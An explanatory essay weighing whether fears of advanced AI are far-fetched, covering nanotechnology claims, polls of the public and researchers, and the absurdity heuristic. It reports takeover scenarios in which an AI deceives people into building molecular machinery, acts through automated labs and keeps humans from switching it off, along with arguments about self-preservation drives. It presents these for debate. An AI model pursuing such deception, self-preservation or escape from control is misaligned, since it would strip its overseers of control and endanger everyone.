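# Is advanced AI too far-fetched to take seriously? The reasons and the arguments on each side

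## The claims that people find far-fetched

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that could match or beat people at most mental work. Since the 1950s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have warned that such systems might escape human control, and a few think a capable enough AI could kill everyone. Many people dismiss the warning because it sounds like science fiction. The hardest part to believe is the idea that an AI could acquire physical technology far beyond ours, including molecule-sized machines that build copies of themselves.

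The warning contains at least four claims, which people often accept or dismiss as one:

1. AI will surpass humans at most cognitive work.
2. An AI that did so could develop physical technology that humans lack.
3. That technology could include molecular nanotechnology: machines of molecular size that build products, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules at chosen positions.
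4. An AI could use such technology to overpower humanity.

A person can believe that AI will outdo humans at most cognitive work and still think molecular nanotechnology is nonsense, because thinking well doesn't guarantee the ability to manipulate matter. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture attacking the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) imagined going through a phone directory with a superfast mind. The mind could quickly compute statistics about the names, but the hands would still move at normal speed. An AI might overcome that obstacle and invent better drugs, batteries and robots, yet find that the proposed molecular machines don't work or that something else works better. Even an AI with remarkable technology might face rivals who also have it.

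A person can doubt the nanotechnology claim and still find the others likely. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will surpass humans at most cognitive work, and a 10% chance of nanotechnology if that happens. The chance of both is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. This person can fairly call the combination far-fetched while still thinking it 80% likely that AI will surpass humans at most cognitive work.

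Some people accept some of these claims and doubt others. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a mostly admiring review of Bostrom's book, gives several examples. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio could imagine computers as smart as humans and with faster access to knowledge, but suspected at the time that growing complexity might then stop AI research from producing anything far above human intelligence. (He has since become one of the best-known people warning about AI.) The economist Robin Hanson took intelligence to be a name for having many good mental modules, with no single place to improve it, so he couldn't see how one project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Someone could share this objection to the takeover claim and still expect machines to do nearly all cognitive work.

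A commenter on the forum post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* gives the clearest example of doubting a proposed technology without dismissing what a superintelligence might build. The commenter thinks that the diamond-like surfaces proposed by K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made molecular nanotechnology famous, turned out to be too nasty to work with. But the commenter doesn't rule out that a superintelligence could make something like his proposals work, and suspects that it would find a much better route. One forum comment is not evidence about chemistry, but it shows that the position is coherent.

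All four claims are about what an AI could do. Whether it would want to do those things is a separate argument. In Brundage's summary, Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that very different goals give an agent similar reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Wilks complains that Bostrom never explains where hostile values would come from. A reader who agrees with Wilks would still have to judge the claims about what such a machine could do.

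### What counts as superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including science and engineering. Computers have long beaten people at single tasks such as arithmetic and chess, so Bostrom's definition, as Wilks quotes it, requires superiority across "many very general cognitive domains". Watson, the IBM program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, doesn't meet either definition. Wilks attributes its win largely to how fast it pressed the button, and calls it a set of shallow techniques with no understanding of the texts it searched.

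The list has to include science and engineering, because the claims about technology depend on them. A machine that wrote better novels and contracts than any human but could do no chemistry would give no reason to expect new physical inventions.

The definition sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum. An AI slightly better than the best human chemist, the best programmer and so on would meet it. People who worry about takeover usually have something much more capable in mind. Bostrom, following the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. So two people can agree that superintelligence is coming but imagine quite different machines. It would be a mistake to accept that the less capable machine is coming and then assume that it would have the powers of the extreme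 one.

### Possible, feasible, probable

"Possible", "feasible" and "probable" mean different things. Something is possible if physical law allows it, feasible if some agent could build it with means the agent has or could find, and probable if it is likely to happen by a stated date.

A road tunnel under the Atlantic is possible, since no law of physics forbids it. Whether it is feasible depends on whether engineers could deal with the pressure, the heat, the cost, and the ridge in the middle where the sea floor is pulling apart. Whether it is probable depends on the date, and a tunnel by 2050 is improbable. An engineer who says the tunnel won't be built therefore doesn't contradict a physicist who says it is possible.

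People arguing about nanotechnology often address different questions. One person says "that's never going to happen", which is a claim about probability. Another replies that living cells are full of tiny machines, which is an existence proof, a working example showing that such things are possible. Both may be right, but neither has addressed whether people could build such machines.

Feasibility also depends on who is building. Medieval masons couldn't have built a tunnel under the English Channel, but one is now in daily use, and the laws of physics haven't changed. Similarly, the claims about AI and technology are that some things human engineers can't build now, and might not manage for centuries, would be feasible for a superintelligence. Human failure so far is some evidence of how hard the task is, but it can't settle what a much better engineer could do. Pointing out that a superintelligence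 would be a much better engineer doesn't help either, unless one can also say something about how much better it would need to be.

The believers who have written most about this do distinguish "possible" from "feasible", at least when they are being careful. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that a one-kilogram sphere of flawless diamond is easy to describe and much harder to make. They concede that nanotechnology could be achievable in principle and still be beyond the first smarter-than-human AIs. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could build it, because they think the problem mostly requires thinking and the testing needn't take very long. The step from possible to feasible depends on those two beliefs, so they are what a sceptic would need to dispute.

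### Where the ideas came from

People worried about intelligent machines before they worried about very small ones. Wilks quotes Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that a thinking machine might think better than we do, and that even if we kept it under control by switching off the power at strategic moments, we would feel "greatly humbled".

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) turned the remark into an argument in the collection *The Scientist Speculates*. He supposed that if we could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, we could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and reach "the level of the baby Newton and better" for a little more. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good expected an explosive development in science to follow, with major advances in medicine every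 month and human scientists perhaps playing a smaller role. He was already claiming that AI could develop technology humans lack, though he had cures in mind.

The better-known version came three years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, leading to what he named an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good wanted it built, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. He expected it to use vast artificial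 neural circuitry, and today's leading systems do run on artificial neural networks. He also anticipated that people would find his argument far-fetched. He found it curious that his point was so seldom made outside science fiction, and added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

Norio Taniguchi, of the Tokyo University of Science, coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for manufacturing to tolerances of a nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) used it for something much more ambitious, an "assembler" that could build other objects and copies of itself. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) describes the assembler as a few hundred atoms across at most, with gears that have single atoms for teeth and turn on pivots made from single chemical bonds. It also refers to a "cult of Nanotechnology", so the suspicion that the subject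 was science fiction began early. Even Foresight International's favourable review of *Engines of Creation* says it is tempting to dismiss the whole thing as "technophilic fantasy", and then gives reasons not to.

The word has caused confusion ever since, because it also covers chip-making methods and ordinary synthetic chemistry, which nobody doubts. Drexler's claims also differ from book to book. Notes of a conversation with him, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015), describe *Engines of Creation* as an attempt to estimate the boundary between what seems likely to be possible in the future and what does not. His later *Nanosystems* (1992), which makes the technical case, discusses a different set of manufacturing capabilities. According to the notes, people sometimes wrongly take a critique of one version as a critique of another. People can misread successes in the same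 way, for example by taking a better computer chip as evidence that assemblers work.

Yudkowsky joined the two lines of thought in a nanotechnology scenario, which he had used for years before restating it in *AGI Ruin* (2022). That work is a long list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think about any subject as people can. In the scenario, an AI that begins with little more than an internet connection designs molecular machinery and gets people to make the first of it without knowing what they are helping with. That machinery builds more capable machinery, until the AI no longer depends on human industry. Humanity then dies too quickly to respond.

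He calls this a "lower-bound model". A lower-bound argument says that an agent could do at least this much, and makes no claim that it would choose this route. The label is easy to miss in a story so vivid, and readers who find the story absurd tend to reply as if he had predicted it. (Whether the warning needs the scenario at all is a further dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their book doesn't.)

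In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from the sequence of its parts. He notes that this question has become less common since AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicted such shapes with great accuracy in 2020. This is a fair point against those critics. But AlphaFold 2 is not a superintelligence, so its success also supports Wilks, who in 2019 doubted that Bostrom knew enough to say that protein folding required one. Predicting a protein's shape is also much easier than designing a working machine of a kind that nobody has ever built.

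### Two reactions

Wilks calls Bostrom's book "much more akin to science fiction" than to a technical study or a philosophical analysis, and he sees HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in the film *2001*, behind its doom scenario. He advises readers of frightening articles about AI to ask first whether the author knows the technology and has worked with it. An author who hasn't may be no better at predicting the future than H. G. Wells or Jules Verne, "who were often wrong, though sometimes right". Wilks considers superintelligence highly unlikely to come about in the way Bostrom imagines, but he also says that nobody should be sanguine about AI.

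Yudkowsky and Soares's *Resources for Chapter 6* lists "Aren't you imagining impossible sci-fi technology?" among the questions that their book answers, and notes that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. Their nanotechnology supplement grants that microscopic factories which run on sunlight and copy themselves may "strain credulity", but replies that algae are exactly that. They also say that a scientist in 1850 would have found it very hard to guess the inventions of the next hundred years, though not hopeless, since scientists have predicted some inventions decades or centuries before anyone built them. They expect that a superintelligence would most likely develop some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, and that humanity would then lose. *AGI Ruin* goes further and treats sudden death for everyone on Earth as the least that losing such a conflict would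 involve. Wilks hears a plot borrowed from the cinema in this scenario, but Yudkowsky thinks it is what being outmatched would look like.

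## What the public and AI researchers say when asked

Unlike Wilks and Yudkowsky, most people haven't spent years thinking about the subject and don't hold firm views on it. In polls, only a minority of the public see little or no risk. Many AI researchers aren't worried, but few of them say the danger is impossible, and most give other reasons.

### The public

In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo News, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said somewhat or very likely, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. So at least one respondent in ten thought humans were likely to lose control of AI but did not think AI was likely to destroy humanity.

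In September 2026 the firm Public First asked a similar question for Politico, polling more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's Ukrainian-language report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* gives the results. Depending on the country, between 55% and 65% said the destruction of humanity by AI was almost certain, or a substantial or moderate risk. On average 12% chose "almost certain". Between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. People who find the idea far-fetched must mostly be in that last group, along with others who think the risk is real but tiny.

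Public First polled on 13–15 September, just after a week of frightening news. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later a senior safety researcher put the odds of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Some of the alarm may fade, but YouGov had found a majority almost a year earlier, so the news can't explain all of it.

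Telling a pollster that humanity may be doomed also takes little commitment. SmarterArticles points out that people who say this keep using AI, and that 85% of chatbot users in the YouGov survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. But people can consistently find today's chatbots useful and fear their successors. Many also apply the belief to policy. In each of Public First's six countries, between 45% and 51% wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI, while 31% to 40% wanted to continue. Americans in a CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, preferred slowing development to stopping it.

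### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks them for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

The fullest news account of the AI Impacts survey is Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in Hungarian. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It got 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The average answer to the extinction question was 18.3%, and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. AI Impacts also asked some respondents two other versions of the question. Across all three versions (1,489 people), 51% gave at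 least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

So nearly half gave less than 10%. Some of them may think the idea is silly. Others may have answered 5%, and someone who sees a 5% chance of human extinction, or something about as bad, can hardly consider it too far-fetched to discuss. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100% in a sample of 1,321 researchers, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a paper that put the same question to 241 AI models.

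These numbers may be skewed, because only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and those who worry about AI may have been keener to do so. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that critics underrate its methods, and it found that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. This is some evidence against bias, but within each group, worried researchers could still have been more willing to reply. The sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find participants.

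Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thinks that asking people for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence.

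The 2024 answers give some support to the worry about wording. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts instead asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098. Those two events sound almost the same, and AI Impacts isn't sure why the answers differ by 56 years. The extinction estimates may be just as sensitive to wording, so the rise from 5% to 10% deserves less weight than the fact that so many researchers gave a number well above zero.

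The news site Cybernews came closer to asking whether researchers find the danger implausible. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, it asked 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers whether an AI able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible, and 7.8% (about eight people) not at all plausible. The survey was small and taken during an alarming news cycle, and "major risk" can mean less than extinction. Still, the five-year limit should have made the risk easier to dismiss.

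NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported a different 10% figure. More than 270 experts estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody added safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so an expensive enough cyberattack would count. The study behind the figure, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), recruited people with knowledge or experience of identifying and dealing with harms from AI. It also let them nominate colleagues and accepted volunteers. It makes sense to ask such a group how different harms compare in size, but their answers are a poor guide to how many researchers think the subject is nonsense.

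### Forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction). LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* covers a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute asked the panel when rapid AI progress might come, how AI will affect the United States over the next 20 years, and how it will change people's ability to make difficult decisions and form meaningful relationships.

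Other recent rounds dealt with robotics, the economy, security and AI research. Of these, only robotics is mainly about physical machines, and a forecast about robots gives little information about molecular nanotechnology.

The public expects slower progress than these experts do. Portfolio reports that the public predicted less progress in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. For example, experts thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and the public's median estimate was 10%. Whatever makes people fear AI, it probably isn't an inflated idea of what it will do in the next few years. (The median expert, in turn, expects much less than the heads of the leading AI companies.)

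### The objections researchers make

In March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presenting the standard arguments that AI could threaten humanity's existence and asking what they thought. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used 42 of those interviews to build a survey. Field had the language model Claude pick out the main objections and replies, then turned the top nine into statements that people could agree or disagree with, some of which expressed the worried side's view.

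Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so the answers concern AI that might invent new technology. The averages in the table use a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

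| Statement in Field's survey | Agreed | Academics' average | Industry average | Safety researchers' average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 3.29 | 3.21 | 4.29 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
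| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

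Since 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have held both views. People who call a risk overstated often still think it deserves attention.

The nine statements do not include the objection that the danger is impossible, or that it sounds like science fiction. Field chose the most common objections, so this is weak evidence that Gates's interviewees rarely objected in those terms. But people may be too polite to tell an interviewer that the topic is silly, and Field reworded the objections to sound neutral.

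Field found that the answers fell into two clusters, and these differ mostly on what goals an AI would have. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that others overstated the risks. Other respondents expected something more like an agent, with drives towards self-preservation and control.

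Several well-known sceptics make the tool argument, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine. Both accused pessimists of projecting human aggression onto computers. Torres (2017) replied in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* that builders destroy ant colonies without hating ants, and that a heat-seeking missile needs no emotions to hit its target. These examples show that a machine can do harm without anger or ambition, though they don't prove that an AI would have dangerous goals.

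Field suspects that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Bostrom's point about self-protection and gathering resources is usually called "instrumental convergence", and 63% of those surveyed had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Scepticism may also cause the unfamiliarity, since someone who finds the subject unconvincing has little reason to study its vocabulary. Field had each respondent read one of four passages, three warnings and an ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed.

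### Impossible in principle

Very few researchers say that human-level AI can't exist. In the Cybernews survey, 3.9% (four people) said that nobody could build AGI, while 22.3% said that it already exists. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers whether they agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI; 51% agreed and 24% disagreed (Tech Brew, 2025). But a researcher could think AGI is possible and still reject "inevitably", because the money might run out or governments might forbid the work.

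Doubt about current methods is much more common. In Field's survey, only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI, and one respondent wrote that neural techniques could never produce it. Of the Cybernews respondents, 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental discovery. In the terms used earlier, these people doubt that AGI is feasible by one route, and most of them could accept that it is possible.

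Some prominent people have gone further. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, collected examples in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He quotes a report in which the AI100 organisation said that superhuman robots were probably not "even possible". Russell complains that AI100 gave no argument for this, and wonders what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

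Russell also answers Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, yet they survive only because humans allow it. Kelly may be right that intelligence has no single scale, but humans gained power over chimpanzees without being better at everything.

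### Too far off

In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google and Baidu, gave the best-known version of this objection when he compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars".

Russell gives two replies. First, when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Second, people are spending vast sums on making AI more capable, whereas nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. Russell thinks a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, eat or drink there.

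The second reply is stronger than the first. In the asteroid story, the astronomers have already found the asteroid, and Ng could say that nobody has found a comparable danger from AI. He could add that early work may be wasted if nobody knows what the dangerous machines will look like. But he can't deny that companies are trying to build them.

Sceptics and people worried about AI risk have sometimes agreed that human-level AI is far off. In 2015, Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* observed that sceptical researchers kept saying that nobody was anywhere near human-level AI and that banning AI research would be idiotic. The blog's author agreed with both points and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too, but still thought the risk deserved attention.

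The objection that advanced AI is too far off gets weaker as the expected dates get closer. In 2016 the researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave even odds of machines outdoing humans at every task by 2061. By the end of 2024 they had moved the date to 2042. In the Cybernews survey, 66% thought that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Cybernews defined AGI less strictly than Field, as a machine that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. When it asked about superintelligence, only 5.9% said that it already exists, and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years. The objection is therefore still easier to defend for superintelligence than for AGI.

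### Less urgent than present harms

When the University College London researchers asked what worried people most about AI, only 3% named an existential risk. Many more named misinformation and fake news (77%), the use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%), according to Tech Brew's summary of the survey. One of Field's respondents said the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", rather than evil AI.

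The 3% is the share of researchers who named the danger as their biggest worry, not the share who believe in it. Someone can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in the coming decades and still worry more about what people are doing with AI this year. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that a larger group worried about controlling future advanced AI, even though most respondents saw today's systems as normal technology.

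AI Impacts let researchers rate many dangers separately instead of choosing just one. For the next thirty years, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals. The order is much the same as in the London survey. But nearly half of the researchers were seriously concerned about badly set goals, though the 3% figure might suggest that hardly any of them believed in that danger.

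### Distrust of those who warn

The complaint about who is giving the warnings has changed over the years. According to Slate Star Codex, the usual response in about 2007 was that people would listen when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed it. Then Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk said they were concerned, and critics replied that no real AI expert agreed with them. In response, the blog published a list of prominent AI researchers who had taken the subject seriously, including Russell, Turing and Good. The list disproves the critics' claim, but it can't show what most experts think, so the surveys are useful.

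Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, attributed the fear to ignorance. He said that new technology has always scared people, whose "fearful minds fill in the details". Russell thinks ignorance can't explain Turing's and Good's concern. Some of Field's respondents distrusted the reasoning more than the people behind it. One dismissed the passage they had read as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another compared its extrapolations to those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says scientific claims must be open to disproof, or they start to resemble religious ones.

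Many warnings now come from people whom AI companies pay or used to pay, which gives a different reason to be suspicious of them. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, a figure he finds absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

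The public seems less suspicious. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, reports from the Politico poll that people consider the researchers' warnings genuine. This doesn't answer Khlaaf, because the researchers could be sincere and still be wrong.

### No route to the physical world

Another objection is that software can't touch anything. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, raises it about biological weapons in the Scripps report. He says a language model might propose a design, but somebody would still have to make it work. He compares this to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole build, and says that if it were easy, drug design would be easy too. In the same report, Soares and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project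 reply that an AI could work through automated laboratories or through people it had deceived. Torres had answered more broadly that a superintelligence could act on the physical world through any electronic device within its reach.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people hold this objection. None of Field's nine statements mentions it. The closest is "we can always turn off AIs that behave badly", which 35% agreed with. Russell calls this perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. He replies that a superintelligence would have thought of it too, and that relying on the off switch is like expecting to beat the Go program AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares. His reply assumes the AI has some way to stop people from reaching the switch, which is part of what Xing's kind of sceptic doubts.

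The polls are even less informative about molecular nanotechnology. Field's statements don't mention it. YouGov and Public First asked whether AI might destroy humanity without specifying how, and the AI Impacts question quoted above doesn't specify the means either. In Portfolio's account of that survey, around 70% of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups get powerful tools such as engineered viruses, but the account doesn't mention self-copying molecular machines. A researcher's answer to the extinction question, whether 1% or 50%, therefore doesn't show whether they think Drexler's machines would work.

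## Whether sounding like science fiction counts against a claim

When people hear that an AI might build molecular machines and kill everyone, few ask about the chemistry, because the claim sounds absurd. They dismiss emails about lottery prizes and neighbours with perpetual motion machines for the same reason, and they are right to, since nobody has time to investigate everything. But people also laughed at the idea of aeroplanes, so it helps to know how often such dismissals are wrong.

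### The absurdity heuristic

The absurdity heuristic is the rule of thumb that absurd-sounding claims are false. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, suggests that it mirrors the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles the typical case. For example, people may guess that a quiet man who loves books is a librarian because he fits their picture of one, forgetting that there are far more salesmen than librarians. In the same way, the less an event resembles what people are used to, the less likely it seems. Yudkowsky's examples are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upwards, dead people coming back to life, and machines thinking, though fewer people would include the last one today.

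He grants that the rule usually works, since the vast majority of objects don't fall upwards. Helium balloons do, though, and anyone who knows the physics can calculate how fast. He says the calculation should then win, however odd the result looks. He thinks the same about other abstract evidence. His example is research that he took to show that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health, which people reject because everyone knows that medicine cures. (That reading of the research is itself contested, so the people who found it absurd may have had a point.)

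Yudkowsky's main objection is that resemblance to the present is not a useful guide to forecasting fifty years ahead, because the surface appearance of the world changes so much in that time. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling shares while claiming that people would soon be able to send a human voice across the Atlantic. His accusers called the claim absurd. Two years later, engineers sent a voice by radio from Virginia to Paris.

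According to Yudkowsky, people over the last few centuries would have done better to say "I don't know" and spread their probability evenly over the possibilities than to use the absurdity heuristic, which rejects claims because they sound absurd. He still thinks there are good grounds for rejecting some claims. As far as he knows, none of the twentieth century's surprises broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already had in 1850. A commenter pointed out that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. Even a very good law may need amending, but conflict with such a law is still a much better reason to reject a claim than the fact that it sounds silly.

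He also suspects that people react more strongly to absurdity when it might mean that someone is cheating them. "I saw a little blue man yesterday" just sounds odd, while "Give me your wallet and a little blue man will bring you a pot of gold" makes people angry. People who warn about AI also ask for things, such as research money, new laws and in some cases a halt to the whole industry, so listeners have a reason to be on guard besides how strange the claim sounds.

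### Counting the failures as well

Under the same post, a commenter accepted that many things which looked absurd a century ago have happened, but called them a "highly self-selected sample". People retell the story of de Forest because he was right, and don't retell those of the many inventors whose absurd-sounding machines didn't work. The commenter also remembered a list of predictions made in 1900 about the next century, perhaps half of which had turned out roughly right, and concluded that the future must be easier to guess than Yudkowsky suggested. Another commenter quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

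An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that 5% of bold claims about future technology come true, and that 60% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones sounded absurd when people first heard them. Out of 1,000 bold claims, 50 are true and 30 of those sounded absurd. The other 950 are false and 855 of those sounded absurd. So 885 claims sounded absurd, and 30 of them, or about 3.4%, are true. Hearing that a claim sounds absurd should therefore lower your estimate of its chance of being true from 5% to about 3.4%.

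In this example, absurdity is weak evidence against a claim, because most bold claims sound absurd whether or not they are true. How much sounding absurd should lower our confidence in a claim depends on how the 60% of true claims that sound absurd compares with the 90% of false claims that do. Someone who looked only at the 50 successes might conclude that the heuristic is worthless because most of them had sounded absurd, while someone who looked only at the 885 absurd-sounding claims might conclude that it works brilliantly because about 97% were false.

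It also wouldn't take much evidence to outweigh the absurdity. An observation five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise the probability from 3.4% to about 15%. And the 5% has to be the success rate for bold claims in general. A rate based only on absurd-sounding claims already accounts for the absurdity, so lowering it again would count the absurdity twice.

A commenter said people call a claim "absurd" to mean either that it lacks surface plausibility or that its probability is tiny, perhaps below one in a hundred or one in a thousand. The commenter disagreed with Yudkowsky in thinking that surface implausibility is a reason to lower a claim's probability somewhat, but agreed with him that it could never justify such a tiny probability for a claim about the distant future.

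Being too confident also makes forecasts worse. Suppose you give ten claims a 1% chance each, and one of them comes true. Someone who gave them 10% each would have assigned about four times as much probability to what actually happened (0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 3.9%, against 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or 0.9%). Someone who said "I don't know" and gave each claim 50% would have done much worse than either, at 0.1%. By this measure, 50% beats 1% only if more than about 15% of the claims come true. If "I don't know" means about 5%, it beats 1% once about 2.5% of them come true. So whether Yudkowsky is right depends on what he counts as admitting ignorance and on how many of the claims people laughed at came true, which he doesn't report.

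### Every argument stops somewhere

Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex, made fun of Neom, a Saudi project that includes a building as tall as a skyscraper and, in his description, as long as Ireland. A reader asked whether he was relying on the absurdity heuristic. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander replied that everybody does in the end. He could have calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, but that would have assumed that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could have checked that assumption by studying Saudi construction costs, but he would still have been assuming that the Saudis have no secret building technology. His only argument for that was that the idea of such technology is absurd.

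His rule is that writers should stop arguing at the first point their readers accept. Few of his readers thought Neom would work, so he could simply mock it. It's different when informed people disagree. As a young man, he looked for rebuttals to a book claiming that scientific studies had proved extrasensory perception. He found only people calling it absurd, which didn't tell him what was wrong with the studies. AI is more like the second case, since many of the researchers in the surveys above take the danger seriously. A critic who wants to persuade them has to say which step of the argument fails.

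People who take advanced AI seriously also reject some ideas as absurd. When Russell asks how anyone could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain, he is treating the idea that evolution happened to reach the maximum as absurd. Most people would agree with him, but far fewer would accept that a computer program could stop everyone on Earth from switching it off, so that claim needs much more argument.

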